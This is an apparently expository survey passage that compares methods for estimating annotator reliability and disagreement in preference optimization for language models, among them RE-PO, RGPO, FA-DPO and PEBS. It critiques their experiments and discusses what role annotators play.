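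The same steps work with IPO, SimPO and CPO, three relatives of DPO that use different losses. RE-PO turns each loss into a probability by comparing its value for the recorded vote with its value for the opposite vote. IPO's loss is a squared error rather than a likelihood, so for IPO the result is a substitute for the original objective.

### Gains with and without annotators' names

In the main experiments, Cao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers to prompts from UltraFeedback. These datasets don't record who voted, and the labels for Llama 3 came from a reward model, ArmoRM, rather than human annotators. Cao and colleagues therefore fitted a single η to each dataset, as if one "virtual annotator" had cast every vote. They added no artificial errors.

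With a single η for all annotators, the method works like that of Christiano and colleagues, except that it estimates the error rate during training instead of fixing it. Christiano and colleagues assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to an η of 0.95. A single η cannot distinguish a careful annotator from a spammer, though Cao and colleagues defend it by pointing out, correctly, that a pool of annotators has an average reliability.

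The experiments measured success with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges a system's answers against reference answers. The figures below are win rates corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. Label smoothing, the simplest alternative, assumes that every label has the same small chance of being wrong, regardless of the probability the model being trained assigns to it.

| Loss | Mistral: standard | Mistral: smoothing | Mistral: RE-PO | Llama 3: standard | Llama 3: smoothing | Llama 3: RE-PO |
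|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 29.7% | 35.5% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.1% |
| IPO | 30.8% | 29.7% | 32.9% | 43.6% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 26.5% | 30.4% | 44.5% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| CPO | 26.3% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.1% |

RE-PO improved on the standard loss in all eight cases, by 3.4 points on average, while smoothing made almost no difference on average. With DPO, RE-PO also beat two losses designed to resist noise. rDPO, which requires the error rate in advance, reached 28.1% and 37.3%, and Hölder-DPO, which ignores extreme outliers, reached 30.1% and 39.3%.

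The largest gain, 7 points for Mistral with DPO, depends on the settings. When Cao and colleagues started η at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9, the win rate was between 30.9% and 31.4%, a gain of less than 3 points. Changing how fast η moves had a similar effect, and at the two slowest speeds the uncorrected win rate fell below that of plain DPO. Some of this variation is probably chance, but the results suggest that 3 points is a better estimate of the gain than 7.

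Cao and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, where 227 identifiable people cast about 184 votes each, and gave each annotator their own η. They again added no artificial noise to the votes. RE-PO raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3. The gains were nearly the same when a different language model was the judge. Most annotators ended with an η close to 1, but a minority ended much lower, even when everyone started at 0.99.

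The MultiPref experiment uses real annotators who disagree, but Cao and colleagues did not run the most important comparison here, which is training on the same data with a single η for all annotators. Training with annotator identities gained 3.0 and 4.4 points on MultiPref, and training without them gained 7.0 and 3.3 points on the other data. The identities may therefore have contributed little, and most of the benefit may come from discounting votes to which the model assigns low probability, regardless of who cast them.

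### The risk that a model discounts its own corrections

A vote may contradict the model's prediction because either the annotator or the model made a mistake. RE-PO cannot determine which from one vote alone, and it gives the least weight to the votes that would correct the model's confident errors.

Suppose the model has learned a common misconception and gives the right answer only a 10% chance in a series of comparisons. One annotator knows the right answer and votes for it every time. At an η of 0.9, each of her votes gets a w of 0.5. If the model's probabilities stayed fixed and each round replaced η with the average w, her estimated reliability would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, then to 0.1, then to 0.01. With RE-PO's slower updates, her estimated reliability would fall below 0.5 after nine batches that include her votes. From then on, the method would treat her as adversarial and train the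 model toward the misconception.

In practice, her votes also change the model's predictions, because they start with a weight of 0.4. The outcome depends on which changes first, the model's predictions or her estimated reliability. If many annotators agree with her, the model's predictions will probably shift toward their view. If she is the only one who knows the subject, her estimated reliability may collapse before the predictions change. This is a smaller version of the mirror problem, since a knowledgeable annotator who disagrees with a mistaken model casts the same votes as an adversarial annotator who disagrees with a correct one.

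Cao and colleagues acknowledge the danger. They prove that the estimates of η converge to the true values from any starting point, but the proof assumes that the model's probabilities are already exactly right. They argue that in practice training starts from instruction-tuned models with reasonable preferences, and they report that they never saw the failure in their experiments.

Their closest test used a model with half a billion parameters. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct, copied the data for one or two simulated annotators, and added errors at known rates. The estimated η followed the true one closely, and when only one of two annotators got worse, only that annotator's η fell. This shows that the method can measure artificial errors when the model's preferences are roughly sound. They did not test the feedback risk, which would require starting from a model with wrong preferences.

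The paper also shows two votes with w values of 0.04 and 0.01. In both cases, the winning answer began correctly but continued into questions nobody had asked, while the losing answer was short and to the point. These look like real labeling errors, but they are two selected examples. People would need to re-judge a random sample of low-w votes to find out how often such votes are errors.

The win rates can't settle this either, because the judge is also a language model. If annotators prefer something that language models generally undervalue, discounting their votes for it could raise a method's win rate.

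### Settling the votes before training starts

Estimating reliability before training the model can avoid this feedback. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) does this with a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

RGPO begins with the model of Dawid and Skene from 1979. Each comparison has a hidden true preference t, which can be the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Each annotator has a table of nine numbers, in which C(t, y) is the chance that they vote y when the truth is t. The table can represent someone who often declares a tie to avoid committing, as well as someone who makes mistakes. The likelihood of all the votes on one comparison is

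sum over t of π(t) × product over annotators of C(t, their vote)

where π(t) is the share of comparisons whose true preference is t. EM alternates, as before, between the probability of each t for every comparison and the values of C and π that best fit those probabilities.

An annotator's reliability is the average of the three entries in which the vote matches the truth, so someone who chose evenly among the three options would get 0.33.

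Next, RGPO takes the most probable t as the label and drops the comparison if that is a tie. It then measures how far the annotators agreed. Leaving out tie votes, it adds up the reliabilities on each side, converts them to shares that sum to 1, and computes the entropy H, which is 0 if everyone agreed and 1 if the sides are equally strong. The comparison's loss in DPO or a similar method is multiplied by

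½ (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

This weight is 0.88 for a unanimous vote and 0.50 for an even split, so an evenly split comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one. The weight also depends little on who voted. In a three-to-one vote where one person has a reliability of 0.8 and the other three have 0.6, the weight is 0.55 if the most reliable person dissents and 0.61 if that person votes with the majority.

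### What RGPO gained, and from which part

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref with the real annotator names and on HelpSteer2, which has several votes per pair but no names. They added no artificial noise. The baselines used the same losses with labels from an unweighted vote, and both sides left out ties. These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, corrected for length:

| Data and loss | Llama 3: standard | Llama 3: RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B: standard | Qwen2.5-7B: RGPO |
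|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

All twelve figures rose. On the uncorrected win rate and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, 4 of 24 figures fell slightly, all for Qwen. The biggest gain, for Llama 3 with SimPO on HelpSteer2, is measured against a poor baseline, since standard training cut that model's uncorrected win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. With RGPO, it was 25.6%, still lower than before training. Without SimPO, the gains range from almost nothing to 3 points.

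Huang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately, using Llama 3 with DPO on MultiPref. The new weights alone raised the win rate from 35.6% to 35.8%, the new labels alone raised it to 37.5%, and both together raised it to 38.3%. So most of the gain came from the new labels.

That choice largely meant discarding comparisons. An unweighted vote makes 12% of the MultiPref comparisons ties, and EM makes 29% of them ties. The training set therefore shrank by about a fifth, which also explains why training time fell by about a fifth. Perhaps removing contested comparisons helps and knowing who voted adds little. Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a simpler filter, which removed votes that annotators had marked as unsure, and found a win rate of 36.1%. But this filter removed only 4% of the votes. A fairer test would have dropped as many comparisons as RGPO did, chosen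 by vote margin alone.

The HelpSteer2 results are even weaker evidence about annotators. Huang and colleagues identified annotators by the position of each vote in the record, so everyone listed third on any comparison counted as the same person. Scoring patterns differed across the six positions. Scores in positions 0 to 2 were higher and varied less, while those in positions 3 and 4 showed larger differences between the two answers. They take this as a sign that the positions carry real information about annotators. The pattern could also arise if the later positions were filled mainly on comparisons where the first few people had disagreed, in which case the positions would differ because of the questions.

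RGPO fixes its labels in advance, so a language model's errors cannot lower the estimated reliability of the annotators who would correct them. RGPO can still underrate annotators who are right when the majority is wrong, as can any method that learns reliability from agreement.

The two methods also produced very different reliability estimates for the same 227 people. RE-PO put most of them near 1, while RGPO's estimates averaged 0.65. Part of the difference is that RGPO has three options and counts a vote as wrong if the hidden truth was a tie. RGPO also has no score gap, so it cannot attribute disagreement to a close pair. Huang and colleagues' claim that their estimates account for difficulty and do not penalize people who judged ambiguous comparisons seems doubtful. If the other votes leave the truth at fifty-fifty, an annotator gets about half credit for either choice, so someone who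 saw only such comparisons would get a low reliability. The lowest reliabilities, below 0.4, belonged mostly to people who had cast very few votes.

### An annotator who knows style but not code

RE-PO and RGPO both assume that a person is equally reliable on every subject. Suppose an annotator follows Bradley-Terry exactly when judging writing style, but cannot read code and picks at random when the answers contain it. Half of her comparisons are about style and half about code, and every pair has a true score gap of 1, so she votes for the better answer 73% of the time on style and 50% on code. If other people's votes have already established the scores, the reversal mixture gives her an η of 0.75, although her true η is 1 on style and 0.5 on code.

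Now suppose that only she and others like her vote on some new pairs, again with a true gap of 1. On style, 73% of the votes go to the better answer. The model corrects for its estimate that a quarter of the votes are reversed, which raises the fitted gap to 3.2. On code, the votes split evenly, so the fitted gap is 0, as if the answers were equally good.

A reward model trained on such votes would give far too much weight to style and none to whether the code works. With separate reliabilities for style and code, the estimated style gap would be 1, and her votes on code would have no effect, so only people who can judge the code would influence that weight.

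Detecting the difference takes a fair number of votes. If she casts 184 votes, the average in MultiPref, and half are on code, the gap between 73% and 50% is more than three standard errors. With 36 votes, the average in the main BBQ experiment, the gap is about one and a half standard errors. Someone also has to know in advance to separate code from style.

Reward models often put too much weight on an answer's length or its agreement with the user and too little on factual correctness. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) attributes much of this to annotators who lack the knowledge or time to judge the answers they are shown. Others have proposed asking annotators only easy questions or giving them an AI assistant. Singhal and colleagues instead adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an annotator's vote on each question is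 expected to match their real preferences. If people can't check the facts in a pair of answers, their votes on that pair should count as weak evidence about whether they value the truth. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted model put more weight on factual correctness than models trained with existing methods.

*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) goes further by modeling what evaluators believe an AI has done. An attentive evaluator with sound values may vote for a program because they wrongly believe it passed its tests. An error-rate model would treat this vote as noise, although it follows logically from the mistaken belief. The approach is difficult because it requires a model of the evaluator's beliefs, and the same votes can fit several combinations of beliefs and values.

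### A flipping probability for each comparison

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the error rate depend on the comparison and ignore who voted. Their method, FA-DPO, short for Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization and presented at the AAAI conference, uses the reversal mixture but replaces 1 − η with a flipping probability for each pair:

ε = σ(ω · h + ω_0)

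For each pair, the list h contains the average and the difference of the two answers' lengths, of their probabilities under the language model, and of their DPO scores. The weights ω determine how strongly each feature raises or lowers the chance of a flip. Swapping the two answers changes none of the features, so ε measures how error-prone the pair is without favoring either answer.

Training alternates between updating the weights ω and updating the language model. Each vote's influence follows the Crowd-BT formula, so it is zero when ε is 0.5. When ε is above 0.5, the vote counts in favor of the answer the annotator rejected.

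Most of the evidence comes from artificial flips. Xu, Ye and colleagues set up a random rule of the same logistic form, based on features of the pair, and reversed every vote whose flipping probability under the rule exceeded 0.8. They tuned the rule so that this affected 10% to 40% of the data. Then they trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, and measured how often its scores picked the right answer on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback:

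| Share of votes flipped | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

Results were similar for larger models. With 40% of votes flipped, FA-DPO reached 78.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 12 points ahead of the next best method, and 78.5% for Mistral-7B, 14 points ahead.

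FA-DPO hardly loses accuracy as the flips increase because these flips follow a rule. Once the method has learned which pairs are affected, it can reverse their votes and learn from them too. The rule was also easy to learn, since the rule and FA-DPO's model of it are both logistic functions of the features. Xu, Ye and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by letting FA-DPO see only the lengths in these tests, but the lengths were enough to estimate the flips well. The estimated flipping probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the true ones and at 0.95 with the average length of the answers. It is much less clear that real annotators' mistakes follow such a rule, let alone that they choose the worse answer more than half the time on some kinds of pair.

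FA-DPO's gains are modest without added flips. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback was 2.3 points above the next best method. But when a language model compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's, FA-DPO won 66.9% of the time and plain DPO won 67.0%. On the other dataset, HH Golden, the pairs are so clear that plain DPO got 98.9% right, and FA-DPO got 99.6%. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI, so even the errors it already had were not made by human annotators.

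FA-DPO has the same feedback risk as RE-PO, and one of its experiments gives some idea of how serious that risk is. The method normally trains the flipping model for a while before the language model starts relying on it. Xu, Ye and colleagues skipped this warm-up on HH Golden with 20% of votes flipped and tried three training schedules. Accuracy fell from 97–99% to 77–85%, about the same as plain DPO's 83.5%. A badly trained flipping model can therefore cancel the whole gain in accuracy. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the language model starts with wrong preferences.

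Their theorems, like that of Cao and colleagues, don't cover the real situation, in which the preferences and the flipping probabilities are both unknown. One shows that training finds the right preferences if the flipping probabilities are correct, and the other shows that it finds the right flipping probabilities if the preferences are correct.

A real preference can also look like an error. Suppose people like detailed answers to most questions but prefer the less detailed of two very long ones. FA-DPO could treat their votes on long answers as flipped and train the model to favor the more detailed one, the opposite of what they chose. This is the mirror problem again, since we can't tell from the votes alone whether they reflect a real preference or an error.

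### Is it better to model the annotator or the question?

Annotator-level methods have the better evidence so far, because they have improved training on real human votes with no artificial errors. RE-PO gained 4.4 points and RGPO gained 2.7 on MultiPref, with the same Llama 3 model and similar DPO baselines. FA-DPO's gains are much larger, but they depend on artificially flipped labels that suit its assumptions, and they almost disappear without those flips.

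The evidence for annotator-level methods is still thin, because neither experiment shows that the gain comes from knowing who voted. A simple test would be to shuffle the annotators' names in MultiPref and train again. If the gain remained, it would have to come from discounting surprising votes or dropping contested pairs, both of which model the question rather than the annotator. Nobody has directly compared annotator-level and question-level methods on the same human votes.

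Neither kind of method would correctly model an annotator who knows style but not code. RE-PO and RGPO would give her one reliability for everything, while FA-DPO would give her the same error rate on a code comparison as a professional programmer. She needs a separate reliability estimate for each subject, but even MultiPref's 184 votes per person would leave only about 18 for each of ten subjects, fewer than annotators cast in the reading test.

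## Annotators who want different things, or have no settled view

All the reliability models described so far assume that the items have a single true order, and giving each annotator a separate reliability for every subject would not remove that assumption. The models can represent annotators who misjudge the order, guess, or report it backwards, but not those who judge carefully and have different preferences.

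### Sixty against forty

Suppose 100 annotators compare short stories. Sixty like plain prose, and the other 40 like ornate prose so strongly that they rank the stories in exactly the reverse order. Everyone is equally careful, and each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with their own scores. If the 60 score story A 2 higher than story B, they choose A 88% of the time, and the 40 choose B 88% of the time.

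A gets 58% of all votes, so a pooled fit puts it ahead by only 0.3. This gap predicts how the next vote from this group will probably go, but it doesn't describe any one annotator's preferences.

Crowd-BT fits these votes best by giving the 60 an η of 1 and the 40 an η of 0. An η of 0 marks the 40 as adversarial, so each of their votes for B counts as a full vote for A. The fitted gap is 2, the same as if all 100 people had preferred plain prose. The sharpness model does the same with values of 1 and −1.

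BBQ cannot reverse votes, so it treats the 40 annotators as spammers. If the scores have converged to the majority's values and each annotator casts 36 votes on pairs like this one, each of the 40 gets a q of about 0.30. A vote for B then counts as 0.09 of a vote, and each annotator's 36 votes together count as fewer than five.

The reliability estimates here measure conformity, since the 40 differ from the 60 only in being outnumbered. Because of the mirror problem, Crowd-BT may not recover the larger group's ranking. If the 40 cast 100 votes each and the 60 cast 50 each, Crowd-BT would reverse the majority's ranking when run from its usual starting point.

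Real minorities rarely want the exact opposite of what the majority wants, but Crowd-BT also handles partial disagreement badly. An annotator who shares the majority's order on half the pairs and reverses it on the other half, with similar score gaps in both halves, gets an η of about 0.5. Crowd-BT then ignores all their votes, including those that agree with the majority. Filters based on agreement can remove such annotators altogether.

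Crowd-BT's output would clearly show the two camps, with 60 values of η near 1 and 40 near 0. An organizer who looked at these values could fit a separate ranking for each camp. The harm comes from treating an η near 0 as proof of bad faith or misunderstanding.

A fit that leaves out the annotator terms is not neutral either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two answers. Everyone scores the first 0.5, while 90% of people score the second 1 and the other 10% find it offensive and score it −10. The second answer's average score is lower, at −0.1, but it wins 56% of the votes because a vote does not record how strongly someone feels, so DPO favors it.

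When people want different things, the pooled ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers are included. In another of the paper's examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better, and adding a third answer that is neither group's favorite changes which of the two ranks higher. The third answer loses to the first in both groups but beats the second in one of them, which raises the first answer's overall win rate above the second's.

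### When dissent is a sign of error

The objection is much weaker when a question has a right answer. If 40 of 100 annotators in the reading test had ranked the texts backwards, they would most likely have misread the instructions and picked the easier text each time. Reversing their votes, as Crowd-BT does, would be correct. The same applies when annotators compare countries by population or faces by age.

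A written standard can serve as a right answer. Suppose a company hires annotators to apply a rule that answers about chest pain must tell the user to seek medical help. An annotator's opinion of the rule doesn't matter here, and someone who often disagrees with the others has probably misunderstood it. The majority could have misunderstood it instead, but the people who wrote the rule can check that with a few gold questions.

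The reading test and the story example could produce identical votes, so the organizer has to use what they know about the question to decide whether to reverse the minority's votes, drop them or fit a second ranking.

### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

If the votes are anonymous, it can be impossible to tell that two camps even exist. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) proved this in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* for a simple model in which each person scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style. The weights differ from person to person, and the aim is to learn how they are distributed across the population.

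The proof uses a population in which half the people have some set of weights and the other half have the same weights with the signs reversed. The two halves' preferences cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50 whatever the weights are. If each person votes on only one pair, even infinitely many people's votes cannot reveal the weights.

The same cancellation applies to the story example. The 60 and the 40 together give A a share of

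0.6 σ(s_A − s_B) + 0.4 σ(s_B − s_A) = 0.2 σ(s_A − s_B) + 0.8 × ½

The right-hand side is the coin-flip mixture with q = 0.2. So if each person in two careful camps casts one anonymous vote, the votes are indistinguishable from those of 20 experts and 80 spammers. The spammer-versus-expert assumption would fit these data perfectly but be wrong about every member of the minority.

One of two ways to distinguish opposed camps from random clicking is to let people choose among three or more answers. Suppose one camp scores three stories 2, 0 and −2, and an equally large camp scores them −2, 0 and 2. The middle story gets only 12% of first choices, whereas random clicking would give it 33%. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 econometrics theorem showing that such choices identify the whole distribution of the weights people give to features. The theorem requires that the features vary enough,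 that the answers people see do not depend on their tastes, and that extreme weights are not too common.

The other way is to collect many varied votes from each known person. Recovering someone's weights completely requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features, which is impractical for a large reward model. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) omit this second way when they restate the result. They call rankings of three or more answers necessary, and they credit the result to the wrong researchers.

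In simulations by Chidambaram and colleagues, a third option helped only a little. The simulated people had three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and each person chose just once, picking the phrase that suited them best. An EM method sorted the people into types and trained a language model for each type. For the two opposite types, the best model correctly predicted 52% and 55% of preferences when people had chosen between two phrases, and 58% for both types when they had chosen among three. Models trained with plenty of data and the true types reached 76% and 77%.

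Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop the assumption about features and allow for people who have no view but must still choose an answer. Anonymous votes between two answers reveal only the average preference. A 50–50 split could come from two camps with firm, opposing preferences, from people whose preferences waver, or from people with no preference.

They show that asking the same person twice reveals lasting disagreement. The more often two different people disagree than one person disagrees with themselves, the more of the disagreement is lasting. For the pair of stories with a gap of 2, three very different crowds give A the same share of the votes:

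| Crowd | Votes for A | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 prefer one order, 40 the reverse | 58% | 49% | 21% |
| 20 experts and 80 spammers | 58% | 49% | 44% |
| Everyone pays attention a fifth of the time | 58% | 49% | 49% |

Only the last column distinguishes them. It cannot separate annotators who waver from those with no view, but an option to abstain can, if annotators use it honestly.

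Saravanan and colleagues tested these ideas only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary votes on each question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 votes that allowed abstaining. Since most chatbot comparisons get only a few votes, an organizer would have to combine evidence from many questions.

### Asking the same person again

Some people have no stable preference to measure. In *Position*, an ICML paper, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should establish whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to questions on several political issues barely predicted their later answers to the same questions.

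Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers people give because they have to say something, and they carry no information about those people's values. Constructed preferences, in the middle, are ones people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They carry some information but can change with the wording. Genuine preferences, at the other end, stay much the same over time and across wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues treat measurement faults separately, such as a rating from someone who did not read the answer.

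To place an answer on the spectrum, they propose four consistency checks that don't compare a person with the majority: asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and asking other questions about the same value.

The researchers looked for inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms, two sets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

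It is harder to say how common such cases are. The paper counts 136 inconsistent pairs of ratings among 683 in PRISM, but only 44 involved the same answer from the same model. In the other 92, people may have had good reasons to rate different answers differently. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences, largely from the content, on the grounds that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But a slip of the mouse or a change of mood would produce the same inconsistent ratings.

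The paper's best-known result concerns harm ratings. According to its abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the average by roughly half as much. In simulated panels of five, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the panel came only from the more consistent half and on 11 when it came only from the other half. The 18.6% may be these two counts added together, in which case filtering flipped about 11%.

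"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here, describing people whose ratings vary a lot among prompts on the same theme compared with random selections of their own ratings. Someone who carefully distinguishes a harmless question about privacy from a dangerous one could count as inconsistent. The more consistent half also judged prompts to be more harmful, so filtering out the rest makes the verdicts stricter. The result shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the people filtered out had no real views.

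Repeating identical questions, as Liu and colleagues proposed, is a better test. Unlike agreement with others, it can distinguish a steady dissenter, even one whose taste nobody else shares, from someone who answers at random. In the story example, on a pair with a gap of 2, each of the 40 would repeat their vote 79% of the time, as would each of the 60, while a spammer would do so 50% of the time.

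Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough for a rough screen. With 20 repeated pairs at a gap of 2 and a pass mark of 14 matches, about 6% of coin-flippers would pass and 11% of careful people would fail. The test is useless on close pairs, because a careful person with a gap of 0.2 between two stories repeats their vote only 50.5% of the time. A weak preference looks like no preference on this test, although it would show up over many votes.

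Self-consistency checks also fail to detect annotators who consistently judge the wrong thing. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can give the same answer whenever a comparison is repeated, even though they are judging different qualities. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups use the same criteria.

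They also consider the reply that Bradley-Terry models with annotator parameters could account for all these problems as noise. They answer that a non-attitude, a constructed preference and a misread question call for different remedies. An organizer cannot work out which remedy to use from a single η or q. Still, one of their own suggestions is to multiply each annotator's training loss by a reliability score, though this score would depend on people's agreement with themselves instead of with the crowd.

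### Correcting for how each person uses the scale

Some lasting differences between annotators have little to do with what they value. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person's 50 may mean the same as another's 70. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by adjusting a finished reward model's predictions to each annotator. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. If r is the reward model's score for an answer, annotator j's predicted rating is

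a_j × r + b_j

The offset b_j describes how generous annotator j is, and the slope a_j describes how far apart they place good and bad answers. A harsh annotator gets a low offset instead of a low reliability.

With only a few ratings per person, separate estimates would mostly fit chance variation, so PEBS pulls each one toward the group average. The weight on a person's own estimate is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

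where τ² measures how much people really differ and V measures the uncertainty of this person's estimate. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the person's own estimate and the group's. With four times as many ratings, V falls to about a quarter, and the person's own estimate gets 80% of the weight.

Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM annotators with at least six ratings each. The typical error in predicting a new rating was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with PEBS. Compared with the shared line, PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% on PRISM and 9.7% on PluriHarms.

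Although predictions improved on average, PEBS made them worse for 28% of annotators, and it beat the shared line only for people who had given at least about five ratings. It pulls estimates for people with few ratings most strongly toward the average, which Raj warns could hurt underrepresented groups if their members rated less. Its performance also depends on the reward model. In a HelpSteer2 test that adjusted for each prompt instead of each annotator, it made predictions of coherence much worse with two of four base models.

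PEBS helps little with pairwise votes. Most of its gain on PRISM came from the offsets, which alone gave 7.5%, while the slopes alone gave 0.7%. When a person compares two answers, their offset is the same for both, so it cancels out. Only the slope remains, and it has the same effect as sharpness. A positive slope never changes which of two answers has the higher prediction, so PEBS left the reward model's accuracy on pairs at 68.3%.

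The 40 annotators who prefer ornate prose would need negative slopes, but PEBS would pull their slopes toward the majority's positive slope. On PRISM, only one of 1,394 annotators ended up with a negative slope. People who want the exact opposite of everyone else are probably rare in such data, although the pull toward the average could hide some milder cases.

### What the annotators are there to do

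Even a perfect model of each annotator's taste would not settle whose taste should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the annotators' role, which developers seldom state. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence, or have some authority to decide how a system behaves.

If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment, a reliable one votes as the designers would. Gold questions written by the designers are the natural test, and the designers may overrule any annotator. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2022. The company said it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences, and it tended to reject applicants who agreed with those researchers less than 75% of the time. By this standard, the 40 could be the reliable ones if the designers like ornate prose.

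Annotators who provide evidence about facts are reliable if they tend to be right. Expertise matters, and agreement is a useful sign of reliability because people who judge the same fact accurately should reach the same answer. This is the role that the Dawid-Skene, Crowd-BT and BBQ models fit best.

When the goal is instead to learn what a population prefers, the annotators serve as a poll, and the 60–40 split is the finding. Coyne advises against testing such annotators by agreement or gold questions, and recommends reporting the percentages instead of a single winner. An individual is reliable if they vote for what they really prefer, and the group is reliable if it resembles the population. Crowd-BT's gap of 2 would be a serious error here because it predicts that 88% of votes will go to A.

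Under the authority model, annotators act like a small legislature whose votes count because its members are a representative group, ideally chosen at random, and because the developer has agreed to be bound by them. Majority rule might still give the 60 their way, but because it is a fair procedure, not because the 40 were mistaken. Reversing the minority's votes would be unfair, because it would count them toward the answer those annotators rejected. The organizer could still check that annotators had read the answers and meant what they clicked, and repeating questions would test this better than measuring agreement between annotators.

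Some of these roles conflict. A company that selects annotators for agreeing with its staff cannot present the results as the public's decision. Vague instructions also cause disagreement. Coyne points out that annotators told to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Some will choose differently from others, and a reliability model will score the less common choice as carelessness.

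Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and giving annotators the role that suits each one. For a chatbot's answer about a medicine, pharmacists could judge whether the dose is correct, and it would make sense to estimate their reliability with a model. A representative group of patients could say which explanation they prefer, and a vote against the majority would count as much as any other.
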